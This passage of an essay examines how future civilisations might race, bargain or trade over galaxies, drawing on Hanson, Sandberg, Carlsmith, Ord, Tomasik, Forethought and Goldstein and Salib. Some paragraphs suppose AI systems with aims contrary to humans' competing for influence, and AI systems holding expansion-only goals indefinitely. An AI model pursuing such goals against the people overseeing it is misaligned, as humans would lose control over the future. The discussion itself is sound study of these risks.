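Ten years later, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) softened this picture. A group of settlers can stay competitive while occasionally leaving a few colonists behind for good. Even if they did so at only a few oases, those colonists would eventually fill the empty ones nearby, and the burnt region would go from dead to lively. Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

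### How much the racers would really burn

The selection effect needs many generations of colonies to change settlers' behaviour, and there may not be that many. Sandberg (2018) points out in *Space races* that there would be few if probes flew directly from our solar system to other galaxies, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme.

He also calculates how much faster a civilisation's probes travel if it burns more of its matter to launch them. If it builds probes from a fraction *f* of its matter and turns the rest into launch energy with perfect efficiency, they travel at √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. Using half the matter for probes gives 87% of light speed. Using a tenth gives a fifth as many probes, at 99.5%, and using a hundredth gives a fiftieth as many, at 99.995%. Once probes are close to light speed, burning more matter hardly increases the distance they can cover.

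It could still win a race. Ignoring the expansion of space, the last of those steps saves about five million years over a billion light years, which is decisive if the first to arrive takes everything. The competition to build faster probes would end once both sides reached the highest speed at which probes can survive collisions with dust and carry enough fuel to brake, because neither side could then outrun the other.

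Sandberg's results are less reassuring about shares. He finds that if two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the richer one can send slightly faster probes to every target and claim them all. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets, but the richer could do the same and come back for the rest later. Only the physical speed limit gives the poorer group much of a chance. So there may be less waste than Hanson feared but a much more unequal outcome, in which a small early lead in wealth decides who owns nearly everything.

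A settler can also race without giving up its other aims. Suppose a civilisation wants to fill the universe with happy lives and its rival wants only to spread. The first can send out probes that spread just as aggressively but carry an extra instruction to start creating happy lives when there is nothing left to claim. The instruction would take up a tiny fraction of a probe's memory. Even if it slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would fall behind by only a hundredth of a light year over ten billion light years. That gap would eventually matter in an endless universe, but the expansion of space limits how far anyone can go. Copying errors needn't corrupt the instruction either, since computers can compare several copies and correct the differences. The settlers would have to wait billions of years to carry out their plan, but it is easier to design a probe that will wait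 that long than to find a person who would.

### Agreeing before anyone leaves

The best way to avoid the waste is to settle who gets what before the race starts. Both rivals in the model would be better off with a binding agreement to spend nothing and split the prize. Such an agreement could give each party the right to particular galaxies, and the parties could build probes that land only where they have permission.

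Hanson explains that while the economy around Earth is still growing quickly, a group that breaks the rules and launches early can expect richer pursuers with better technology to overtake it. That threat weakens as growth and invention slow down. Eventually the fastest settlers are so far away that nothing sent after them can catch up, and it is too late to coordinate.

There is some reason to hope that the parties would wait long enough to talk. Sandberg calculates that for a journey of a billion light years, delaying the launch by a year is worthwhile if it makes the probe faster by one part in a billion. Rational rivals might therefore hold off until their technology stopped improving. But the richer side would win if both sides waited, which gives the poorer side a reason to launch early and in secret. An agreement that offered the poorer side a decent share would remove that reason,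 and the richer side would give up little of what it values if its values were satiable. If its values were linear, it would give up much only if it was worried about waste, cheating or losing its lead.

Once settlers occupy a star system, they may be able to defend it with few resources. Hanson expects an invasion between stars to use up more resources than the invader could gain from even a moderately developed colony. Sandberg adds that the defenders could threaten to destroy their resources rather than hand them over. If they are right, the boundaries would need little outside enforcement after settlement, and the agreement would only have to govern the race to settle.

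They could be wrong. Hanson allows that long-range weapons might need few resources to destroy a colony, even if they couldn't capture it. The most efficient structures in space might also be too large to dodge an attack, so defending a system would mean building much less productive ones. Nobody can test any of this now, so confident claims about wars between galaxies deserve suspicion.

### Values with a built-in advantage

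The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates this kind of waste from a harder problem. Agreement can fix the waste when every party would rather keep the resources than burn them. The harder problem is a party that values expansion and consumption for their own sake. It would use each galaxy only as fuel for reaching the next, so if it agreed to stop burning resources, it would give up the only thing it wants. Carlsmith calls such parties locusts, though he regrets that the label makes them sound like pests.

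Whether they would win depends on what AI researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a mathematical proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then copy that strategy. For the long-run future, the assumption is roughly that people with good values can keep their share by copying whatever their rivals do to gain influence.

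The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines that AI systems with aims contrary to ours control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If the humans split into 99 groups, each as good as the AI at acquiring influence, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI, leaving humans with 99% of the universe. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor. An AI that wanted only paperclips would gather energy and build probes in the same way as someone who wanted happy lives, and the two would differ only in what they did at the end.

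This is more reassuring than it may sound, because it doesn't require humans themselves to be competitive. Carlsmith expects machines to outperform people at almost every job. But a person can have an AI system work for them and use the proceeds as they like, so human values could keep their share even if human labour were worthless.

Rivals are no longer evenly matched when some of them care about how they compete as well as what they win. A locust can burn a galaxy to go 1% faster, but anyone who wanted to live there would have to destroy what they came for to do the same. Less exotic rivals could also gain an advantage by lying and breaking promises where decent people wouldn't, by using methods that cause great suffering, or by acting before they have thought about whether they should. People who care about humans also have to protect fragile bodies that an opponent can hold hostage.

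Several of these disadvantages look smaller on inspection. A party that keeps its promises is a better partner for treaties, and treaties could matter more than deceit in a contest that everyone has reason to avoid. Protecting ten billion people would take a negligible share of even one galaxy's resources. Taking time to think sacrifices little, because the reachable universe shrinks so slowly. The delay becomes a serious disadvantage only if a less thoughtful rival can claim galaxies in the meantime, which is another reason for an early agreement.

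Threats are harder to answer because Taylor's argument concerns games in which the total is fixed, whereas the parties here can destroy resources, and some will mind the destruction more than others. Someone who doesn't care about animals can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over a galaxy. The Forethought essay warns that people with good values may be less willing to make such threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. A law against threats would help, but according to the essay, some parties might not accept one, and it might not last.

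Carlsmith argues that locusts could emerge gradually, even though hardly anyone wants to burn galaxies for the sake of it, because competition rewards any group that starts to value money, growth or power for their own sake. Hanson makes a related argument in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* that the living world is the result of billions of years of competition to make the future resemble oneself, first among organisms and later among cultures and empires too.

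Yet he also notes that this competition has produced few groups that plan for the distant future. Investment returns have long exceeded economic growth, so a patient group could have cheaply bought a large share of the future by saving and reinvesting. Hardly any have done so, although religions and ideologies do invest heavily in converting people and teaching the young. Hanson thinks the most likely reason is that cultures haven't yet found reliable ways to carry out long plans. Present-day institutions are therefore unlikely to become locusts. AI systems are a greater concern because they might be able to keep the same goal for much longer.

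### Limiting the competition

If locusts can't be bargained with, the remaining option is to stop them from appearing or growing powerful. Carlsmith considers bans on creating minds with such values, and broader limits on settling space, reproducing, developing technology or building weapons. He thinks the best futures would probably need many restrictions of this kind, but the prospect clearly frightens him. A tyrant could use the same powers, or they could stop a civilisation from changing before it had learned what was worth wanting. The restrictions might also fail, because selection goes on at many levels at once, including inside whatever body enforces them.

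How much control is worth accepting depends on how bad an unrestrained race would be. Locusts that won such a race would have to be intelligent enough to build spacecraft and solve new problems, and if any sufficiently capable mind is conscious, a universe of them might contain a great deal of experience. Whether it would contain anything we would recognise as good is less clear. One participant in the discussion *When does competition lead to recognisable values* argues that a sufficiently capable AI system wouldn't need curiosity or playfulness, because it could work out when exploring or playing was useful and do so purely as a strategy. It could cooperate in the same way, but someone who is loyal only while it benefits them isn't a friend. This seems right, because friendship depends on motive. Knowledge might survive better, since a fact discovered for gain is still true.

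The choice would be less stark if settled systems were easy to defend. Locusts could then take only what nobody had claimed, and a narrow rule against minds that do nothing but expand might be enough, leaving everyone else free to live as they pleased. No rule made on Earth would bind aliens, but Hanson and colleagues estimate that any meeting with them is a very long way off. Someone would still have to enforce the rule, because a single launch could be impossible to recall. Whoever could detect and stop every forbidden launch could probably stop the permitted ones as well, and so decide who got the galaxies. Even people who fully agreed about the danger of locusts would therefore have reason to compete to be the enforcer.

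## The case that trade can satisfy most values at once

People who disagree about how the galaxies should be used can still help each other, because they rarely care equally about the same things. One group may badly want something that another can provide while giving up very little that it values. With enough such trades, the future could be positive-sum in value even if the parties never agree, and a party with a modest share of influence could still get most of what it wants.

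### Trading across a moral disagreement

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how farm animals suffer, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to charities that fight poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but giving up meat would be only a small inconvenience to him. Victoria cares about poverty, but only enough to give about $100 a year. They agree that he will stop eating meat if she gives 1% of her income to fight global poverty. Without either changing the other's mind, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year sent to the poor by changing his diet, and Victoria roughly doubles what she achieves for animals by giving a modest sum.

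This is a moral trade because each of them thinks it makes the world better by their own moral view. Ord also applies the term to deals in which only one side has a moral motive, such as paying a stranger to give up meat.

Even people on opposite sides of an issue can trade if they agree about something else. Suppose two colleagues each plan to give $1,000, one to a campaign for gun control and the other to a campaign against it. If the campaigns are equally effective, the donations cancel out, and both colleagues would prefer to send the money to Oxfam, which they both support. They may still want this deal if they disagree about how effective the campaigns are. If each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other, each sees the two donations together as equivalent to giving $500 to their own campaign. The deal would instead send $2,000 to Oxfam, so both should agree to it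 if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as at their own campaign.

People seldom make such deals, and Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats. They could each leave money with a third party and forfeit it if they cheated, but no contract can establish what Paul would have done without the deal. If he was about to become a vegetarian anyway, Victoria gains nothing from it. Offers of payment can also encourage bad behaviour. For example, people who don't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay them to stop.

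People have tried a few times to organise markets for political trades. In 2000 and 2004, thousands of American voters used websites to look for someone in another state to swap votes with. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to cancel Republican donations against Democratic ones and send the money to charity, but it closed before matching any, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

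Deals over galaxies might avoid part of the problem, because a buyer can be fairly sure that a galaxy's owner wasn't about to give it away. But this assumes that the parties already own something, and at present they are competing over who will own what.

### Giving up a chance of everything

Factions competing to control the future would be in something like a lottery whose winner decides what happens everywhere. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that they would usually do better to compromise, even if each had a good chance of winning outright.

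He imagines a race between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature as it is, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. Whichever side first builds an AI system with general intelligence will impose its values on everyone. Each side scores its own victory as 100 and its defeat as 0. If they are equally likely to win, each has an expected score of 50.

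But suppose the ecologists care more about the variety of species and about large, majestic animals than about the number of termites. The two sides could agree to remove 60% of the wild animals that suffer, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, while keeping some members of every species. They could also add lifelike robots or simulations that don't suffer. If the ecologists consider this about 60% as good as victory, both sides get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50. Both gain because each gives up things it cares about less in return for what it wants most.

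When the odds are uneven, the settlement favors the side more likely to win. In Tomasik's next example, the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. If the welfarists get a value of *w* from a settlement, the ecologists can get at most 100 − *w*²/100. Neither side will accept less than it expects from the race, which is 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists. A wide range of settlements meets that condition, so Tomasik chooses among them using a rule proposed by John Nash, which selects the settlement with the largest product of the two sides' gains.

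| Welfarists get | Ecologists get | Welfarists' gain | Ecologists' gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 28 | 92.16 | 8 | 12.16 | 97.28 |
| 34 | 88.44 | 14 | 8.44 | 118.16 |
| 40 | 84 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 44.72 | 80 | 24.72 | 0 | 0 |

The product is highest when the welfarists get about 34 and the ecologists about 88, so both do better than they would by racing.

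This is a good argument for peace, but both sides still have reason to compete for influence. With even odds, the same curve and rule would give the ecologists only about 63 points. Raising their chance of victory from 50% to 80% gains them about 25 points, even if both sides always intended to settle. The odds of victory work like the threats in Nash's first stage of bargaining, which affect only where on the frontier the parties end up. Tomasik accepts that power decides the terms. He expects concern for wild animals to grow, so he wouldn't want its supporters to settle early for too little, just as the founders of a promising company might refuse to sell.

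People with modest wants have the most to gain from trade. An egoist who wants only one immortal copy of herself has almost no chance of winning the race, but a settlement could give her the copy while taking almost nothing from everyone else. Tomasik suggests that such people could bargain as a group, much as employees join a group insurance plan.

A few parties would rather fight than trade. If someone thinks a happy brain's value rises with the square of its size, half the matter in the universe is worth only a quarter as much to them as all of it. They would therefore value a 50% chance of getting everything twice as much as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such values are rare.

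It is odd that rivals fight so much if settling is so attractive. Two evenly matched bull seals, for example, could split a harem of 100 cows and avoid injury. Tomasik isn't sure why they don't, but one possibility is that rivals disagree about who would win or have a reason to bluff. People also hold some values sacred, and offering them money to give one up can make them less willing to compromise. They may be more willing to concede one sacred value in return for another.

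Better forecasts could help rivals agree on the odds, but they wouldn't stop the winner from breaking its promise once it had no opponents left. Promises are even harder to check over long distances. Our supercluster, a group of galaxies, is 110 million light years across, so delegates from its edges would need 110 million years to meet at its centre and send back their decisions. Tomasik therefore thinks a bargain would be easiest to strike before anyone launches a probe. Instead of each taking its own region, the factions could send the same mixture of settlers everywhere. No faction could then cheat by settling more than its share, and the factions in each galaxy could watch one another. Either way, the bargain would hold only if the settlers' values stayed the same for billions of years, which he expects to be very difficult to ensure.

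### Near galaxies and far ones

Trade works best when the parties want different places. Forethought imagines a society in which most people have fairly ordinary moral views and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who think the best future is the one with the most wellbeing. The majority could shape the Milky Way to suit themselves, and the utilitarians could have all the other reachable galaxies. Both groups would get nearly the best future they can imagine, because the utilitarians would give up only one galaxy out of the billions that the fastest probes could reach, and few people in the majority ever wanted to use the others.

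The groups might not trust each other to keep this bargain. Ord observes that under most forms of consequentialism, the family of views that judge acts by their results, people should break a deal if doing so would improve the outcome and they couldn't be penalized. Total utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism. The utilitarians would gain very little by coming back for the Milky Way, but they would still gain something, so the majority would want a way to defend itself.

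At technological maturity, people would still differ in their preferences about location and kinds of resource, in their patience and in their attitude to risk. Forethought suggests that trade based on different expectations about the future may decline, because investors with superintelligent advisers should disagree less often about what will happen.

A plan called a stratified utopia would apply the same principle to a much wider range of values by dividing space into layers around Earth. Earth would go to people who want something close to ordinary life without its cruelty and extreme poverty. The layers beyond would go to people who want to live for centuries, redesign their bodies or live in virtual worlds. The furthest galaxies would go to people with aims that hardly anyone today would recognise as a good life, such as filling space with the most efficient possible form of happiness.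 People who want to maximise wellbeing over billions of years can wait to reach a galaxy a billion light years away, which is of no use to someone who wants to raise children and see friends at the weekend.

Critics of the plan object that many rival values would want the outermost layer. This objection seems right, and the problem is serious because nearly all the resources are there. Suppose ten equally strong groups with linear values each want to fill the distant galaxies with something different. They lose almost nothing by leaving the Milky Way alone, but they still have to divide everything else, and an even split gives each only a tenth of what it wanted. The layers settle the dispute between ordinary and exotic values, but not the disputes among exotic values.

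Distance also doesn't satisfy people who object to what happens in someone else's layer. Tomasik's welfarists would object to wild animals suffering anywhere. They might still accept one wild planet in exchange for influence over a billion others, because their concern grows with the number of animals. Someone who cared only about ending suffering on Earth would have no reason to accept that deal. Two religions that claim the same hilltop also can't both have it, no matter how much space is available elsewhere.

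### Using the same galaxy twice

Two parties that want the same galaxy may be able to use it for both their purposes. Forethought calls two views resource-compatible when the same resources can satisfy both almost fully. For example, one group may think that only bliss matters and another that wisdom matters most. If they split the resources evenly, the first might create blissful fools and the second wise people who aren't especially happy. They could instead create one society whose members are both blissful and wise. Such a society is a "hybrid good", something that people with different views can both value even if neither would have chosen it alone.

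Suppose the shared society is 90% as good, on each view, as using the same resources for that view alone. Each side then gets 90% of the value it would get from controlling everything, compared with 50% from an even split. Any shared society that scores above 50% on both views is better for both sides than the split. With ten equally strong groups, it only has to score above 10% on each view to be better than an even split, but it has to satisfy ten sets of requirements at once.

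Parties with linear values can sometimes gain from trade too. Tomasik imagines one party that wants paperclips and another that wants flourishing simulated minds. The first needs planets for the iron and carbon in steel, while the second needs stars for power. If each starts with half of everything, they can swap planets for stars, and each may end up with nearly twice as much of what it wants.

He also describes a rivalry between a party that values paperclips and one that values staples, in which a staple can be designed to hold a paperclip inside. The staple party can offer to include the paperclips in return for a larger share of resources than its strength alone would get it. A party that can serve another's values using few extra resources has some bargaining power even if it would probably lose a fight.

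But these cases depend on the parties' aims happening to be compatible. Forethought expects little gain from trade when two linear values each have a very specific target. Suppose one arrangement of matter produces a thousand times as much of what the first view values as any other, and a different arrangement does the same for the second. Any single arrangement used for both would give at least one of them no more than a thousandth of its best outcome. They would do far better to split the galaxies, though each would then get only half of its best outcome.

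This can make people with similar values poor trading partners. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both think worship matters most but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment. Annie or Bob could worship in a forest that Claudia wanted to preserve, but no act of worship would satisfy both Annie and Bob. Similarly, two utilitarians who disagree about which experience is best may have less to offer each other than either has to offer someone who just wants a quiet life on Earth. How much trade would achieve therefore depends more on how common linear values turn out to be, and how exact their targets are, than on whether people's values are broadly similar.

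People have a reason to reach an agreement early besides the uncertainty about who will win. Many want a comfortable life first and would spend only what was left on something they could never get enough of. If they bargained now, the promise of a comfortable life might give them most of what they want. Forethought points out that once they were all rich, they would be bargaining only over the wants that are hardest to satisfy.

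### When bargaining does harm

Either party to an ordinary trade can refuse and be no worse off than if the other had never made an offer. Threats remove this protection, because someone who is threatened may think the world is worse than if the threat had never been made, whether or not they give in.

Forethought treats threats as one of the greatest dangers to a future built on bargaining. On many moral views, bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, and some bad things may take far fewer resources to produce than the good that would make up for them. If so, parties that carried out their threats could destroy most of the future's value while using only a small fraction of its resources. Little public research exists on how likely this is, partly because writing about threats can make them more likely.

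Nobody can be certain which moral view is right, but according to most of the views that Forethought considers, the future would be much worse if parties carried out threats. Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent them, even if that requires considerable sacrifices. If prevention worked, trade could make a nearly ideal future achievable on most of those views, with linear values as the main exception.

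### Who should set the rules

For trade to work, someone has to record who owns what, enforce contracts and stop threats. The choice of rules also affects who benefits from trade. Forethought warns that under simple majority rule, a majority could ban something they mildly dislike even if a minority valued it above everything else.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue that humanity already has most of the right institutions, namely markets and elected governments that correct market failures. People's choices in markets can reveal preferences that they couldn't have described to a central planner. Elections let voters remove a bad government without having to know what a good one would do. Constitutional rights can protect minorities from the kind of ban that worries Forethought. Goldstein and Salib think that most of these advantages would survive advanced AI and space settlement,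 and that some would grow, since AI could make it much cheaper to negotiate deals and check that people keep them.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that trade would end between parties with linear values. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers. Both would benefit, because faster ships would reach galaxies that are about to move out of range, and better computers would get more out of each galaxy. The gain from faster ships looks small, because so few galaxies move out of range each year. Better computers could be worth far more, but the parties could collect that gain only once, so trade could still end, but later. Goldstein and Salib mention that useful inventions may never run out, in which case trade might never end.

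Their main disagreement with other writers on the distant future is about the "long reflection". Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that, once society is safe from catastrophe, it should spend a long period, perhaps centuries, working out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars.

Goldstein and Salib consider how a long reflection would work in practice. At 3% growth a year, an economy becomes about 360 times larger in 200 years, so society would change enormously while people were still deliberating. A government could prevent that only by holding back growth, and might also have to ban space settlement and AI development. Without such restrictions, Goldstein and Salib can't see how a long reflection would differ from what liberal societies already do, which is to argue about values and revise their conclusions. A superintelligent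 AI system could perhaps do centuries of thinking in an hour, but a government would then have to either impose the system's conclusions on people who disagreed or let it make its case like anyone else, and it might not persuade many people.

However, some mistakes are unlikely to show up in market prices or election results. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't vote, go on strike or buy their way out. Forethought adds that people could one day design digital servants that never complain, even if something was wrong with how they lived. Trade protects such beings only if someone with resources cares about them. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge a related weakness in their case for markets, which equates welfare with people getting what they prefer. If welfare is something else, such as pleasure or friendship, a well-run market could keep producing the wrong things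 indefinitely.

Society could avoid some of Goldstein and Salib's objections to reflection by continuing to grow and postponing only the launch of probes to other stars. On Tomasik's figures, the Sun gives out about 40 trillion times as much power as humanity used in the 1970s, so there is room for 360-fold growth without leaving the solar system. Waiting would also put very few galaxies out of range. But, as with a ban on locusts, someone would need the power to stop every launch, and that power could easily outlast the reflection. Goldstein and Salib's worry about illiberal government therefore applies fully here. Their approach has a weakness too, because voters can't reverse a mistaken launch once the probes are travelling away at nearly the speed of light.

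Goldstein and Salib admit that liberal institutions would also have to change, perhaps radically. If every AI system had a vote and anyone could copy one that shared their politics, whoever could afford the most computers could buy an election. They suggest denying the vote to systems that merely carry out an owner's wishes. For systems with aims of their own, the law could limit copying or cap their combined share of the vote. Many of these rules would have to be in a constitution, so that an ordinary majority couldn't repeal them. But a cap on the AI vote would itself divide influence between humans and machines, and people would probably have to agree on it before they knew how many machines there would be or what aims they would have.

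## How far value keeps rising with resources

The cases for sharing and for trade are both strongest when extra resources eventually add little value. People therefore have more reason to fight over the cosmic endowment if the billionth galaxy would be worth as much to them as the first.

### One good galaxy out of twenty billion

Suppose our descendants fill the Milky Way with flourishing societies and leave every other galaxy empty. Some moral views imply that they have achieved nearly everything worth achieving, and others that they have achieved almost nothing. To compare such views, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, assign extinction a value of 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve a value of 1. They value other futures by comparing them with gambles between these two. For example, a future has a value of 0.5 if getting it for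 certain is as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction.

A moral view is bounded if value has a ceiling that no amount of resources could exceed, and unbounded if it doesn't. Satiable values are bounded, and their ceiling is low enough to approach with limited resources. If getting near the ceiling took a billion galaxies, someone with only a thousand would in practice act as if their values were linear.

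The table applies the three curves from earlier to energy, counting today's level as zero. It uses Tomasik's figure for the Sun's output, 40 trillion times humanity's, and treats every star as equally bright. Each entry compares a future with one that uses all 20 billion galaxies equally well.

| What our descendants use | Satiating | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | over 99.99% | 39% | 1 part in 5 × 10^21 |
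| The Milky Way | over 99.99% | 71% | 1 part in 20 billion |

Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside the logarithmic column, which covers views on which value rises ever more slowly but without limit, because they think these views share most of the difficulties of the other two kinds.

Estimates in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) show what the linear column means in lives. Our local supercluster has about 10^13 stars. Bostrom estimates that a computer built around one star could perform 10^42 operations a second and that a human brain performs at most about 10^17. Computers around all the stars could therefore run 10^38 human minds at a time. If each mind lives for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means about 10^29 fewer lives. Even if only biological humans count, with ten billion around each star, the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second.

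This is a loss of value on the same scale only if each happy life counts in full, however many others there are and whenever it takes place. Bostrom thinks this assumption can be weakened. Someone who also values diversity, which could level off as the population grows, could still reach a similar conclusion if a significant part of what they value keeps adding up.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though the numbers seem to be a reason for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to make an existential catastrophe one percentage point less likely. The reference entry *astronomical waste* notes that later writers often use his phrase for the loss from never expanding, or expanding badly, rather than from delay.

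People who count lives in this way needn't compete with each other, but they have a strong reason to compete with anyone who would leave galaxies empty, because losing the last galaxy would be as bad to them as losing the first.

They might also be dissatisfied with a universe full of free and happy people. If value adds up region by region, some arrangement of matter must produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. If that arrangement is more than twice as good as almost any other, most other ways of filling the galaxies would achieve less than half of the possible value. Forethought cites a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what unfamiliar minds could feel, but it counts against assuming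 that all good lives are about equally good.

Linear values are most troubling for the gambles they justify. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, without war and with almost no human or animal suffering. If this society stayed within our solar system, someone with linear values would give it up for a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. Few people would want anyone to take that gamble, which suggests that few have linear values about humanity's future, or at least that they haven't noticed what such values imply.

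### Where the ceiling might be

A ceiling on value would avoid this result. MacAskill suspects that people believe in a ceiling because of common-sense intuitions like these, in which case it must be very low by cosmic standards. He thinks a common-sense utopia within the solar system would already be more than halfway to the ceiling. If so, one good galaxy would be almost as good as twenty billion, and people who shared this view would have very little reason to fight over the rest.

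But if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, including whatever aliens have created, humanity's contribution may be too small for any levelling off to show. Suppose value follows the satiating curve and the universe already contains a million units of good things. If humanity can add two more, the second adds 99.9998% as much value as the first. Anyone who holds this view should value additional galaxies almost exactly as someone with linear values would.

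The ceiling could instead apply only to the value humanity adds. This is closer to the common-sense intuition, but it can lead someone to prefer one gamble to another even though the other offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value.

Someone who accepts such a ceiling also has to decide how to count bad things. One way is to score the good and the bad separately, each with its own limit, and then subtract. Suppose the two limits are equally large, and a single star system of happy lives or of misery gets more than halfway to its limit. If our descendants settle 10^22 star systems and all goes well except in one, which is full of misery, the future falls below half of the best possible value. If misery counts for more than happiness, or has no lower limit, even less of it would be enough.

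The other method subtracts the bad from the good first, then applies the ceiling to the result. A future can then contain a fair amount of misery and still rate highly, but tiny changes can make an enormous difference. If galaxies of happiness exactly balance a million galaxies of misery, the future is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it more than half as good as the best possible future. Forethought finds this hard to believe, and concludes that on most plausible views, a near-best future is difficult to achieve.

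The two methods give the same result for a future with one good galaxy and only empty space beyond it, but their results can differ sharply if someone else uses the other galaxies. Under the first method, a single cruel settlement a billion light years away could ruin an otherwise excellent future. People who hold this view would need few galaxies of their own, but they would want a say over what happened in all the others and would be easy to extort.

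What powerful people want matters more for predicting conflict than which moral view is most plausible, and their wants may not fit any of these categories. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) mentions a person who is content as long as their friends and family live well and the future isn't terrible. He also thinks that most people today probably don't rank futures precisely enough for anyone to assign numbers to them. It is therefore unclear what they would want if they had to decide what to do with galaxies.

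Being unsure which view is right doesn't necessarily make someone easier to satisfy. Suppose a person divides their belief equally among three views, two bounded and one unbounded. If the best future has a value of 1, common-sense utopia has a value of 0.8 on each bounded view and 0.0001 on the unbounded one. The average is about 0.53, so they would prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a 50% chance of the best future.

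This average assumes that the best future is worth the same amount on every view, which leads to a strange result. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who averaged this way would have had to cut the unbounded view's weight in everyday choices to less than a billionth, just because there was more to gain. Forethought thinks that more reasonable methods give unbounded views greater weight than bounded ones when the choice is between good futures, though it warns that all such comparisons are difficult. Someone unsure whether value is linear might therefore compete for galaxies almost as hard as someone who was sure of it.

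### Will the rich run out of selfish wants?

Most people want some things for themselves and some for others. A person can eat only so many meals and sleep in only so many houses, but there is nearly always someone else to help. Economists can represent this by giving a person who spends *x* on themselves and *y* on others a utility of *k* ln *x* + *y*. That person spends only on themselves until *x* reaches *k*, and gives away everything beyond that.

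If *k* is $1 million a year, someone with an income of $2 million gives away half, and someone with $1 billion gives away 99.9%. A less altruistic person gives away the same shares, but at higher incomes. If they care a thousandth as much about others, *k* rises to $1 billion, and they give away 99.9% of an income of $1 trillion. So if AI makes people millions of times richer, most of the world's resources might go to altruistic ends even if people are only slightly altruistic.

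Today's billionaires don't fit this prediction very well. MacAskill puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion in 2025. At a real return of 5%, they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their capital, but they give away only about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Split evenly among roughly 3,000 billionaires, the income would be about $270 million each. With a threshold of $10 million a year, the formula predicts that they would give away 96% of it.

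The $50 billion is a rough estimate. People with more than $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth. If giving is proportional to wealth within the group, billionaires gave a little under $50 billion. The 50 largest donors in the United States gave about $16 billion in 2024, and a third of the world's billionaires live there, which suggests a similar worldwide total, although some of those donors weren't billionaires.

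Billionaires look more generous when one compares their giving with their spending. They reinvest most of their income, so gifts may make up 20% to 50% of what they spend. Some may be saving to give more later. But reinvested wealth also brings control over companies and, through them, over other people, which an owner may want even after running out of things to buy. The share of wealth that people give away also doesn't rise much as they get richer, and within rich countries it may even fall. We can't infer from this how someone with a galaxy would behave, but it weakens the expectation that altruism becomes people's main motive once they have enough.

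The argument has a deeper problem. As resources grow, the desires that come to dominate are those that level off most slowly, and these needn't be altruistic. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want as many happy copies of themselves as possible. A ruler might want ever more shrines to their own image, and a collector might want galaxies just to own them. Bostrom noted in 2003 that one person's gains from wealth might not level off. Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money, but money can't yet buy him a much larger mind or a billion years of life.

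Other people could devote their resources to an ideology, sincerely believing that they were improving the world while filling it with monuments, rituals or kinds of mind that everyone else considered worthless. Two such people with different ideologies could both be entirely unselfish and still compete for the same galaxy.

We may learn very little about wants of this kind from how people behave today. Suppose someone's utility is log *r* + *r*/10^12, where *r* is their wealth as a multiple of today's. At a million times today's wealth, the logarithmic part contributes about 14 and the linear part one millionth, so neither the person nor anyone watching would notice the linear part. At 10^20 times today's wealth, the logarithmic part contributes about 46 and the linear part 100 million. A want too weak to have affected any human choice so far could therefore determine nearly everything this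 person did with galaxies.

Nobody knows how common such wants are. Forethought observes that few people today have values on a cosmic scale, and that those who do are unusually likely to be altruistic. It expects this difference to shrink as wealth and AI-assisted reflection lead more kinds of people to linear values. As a rough guess, if 1% of people were altruistic, altruists might make up 10% of those with linear values. Even then, the other 90% would want the galaxies for something else, and the altruists might not agree with one another.

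### Having more than other people

Some people will want the largest fortune or the grandest art installation in the galaxy, and no amount of growth can give that to everyone. The economist Fred Hirsch made this argument about rich countries in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Factories can produce more washing machines but not more top jobs or quiet cottages in a crowded countryside. As people grow richer, they spend more of their money competing for these positional goods. Much of the effort cancels out, just as no one sees a parade better when the whole crowd stands on tiptoe.

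Space settlement would ease some of the shortages Hirsch described, such as the shortage of quiet cottages, which people could build on a million planets. It would not ease competition for rank, because only one person can be the richest.

In *Is more always better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) tried to measure how much people care about relative standing. They asked 257 students, teachers and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year and others would earn $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 and others would earn $200,000. About half preferred the first world, although they could buy only half as much there.

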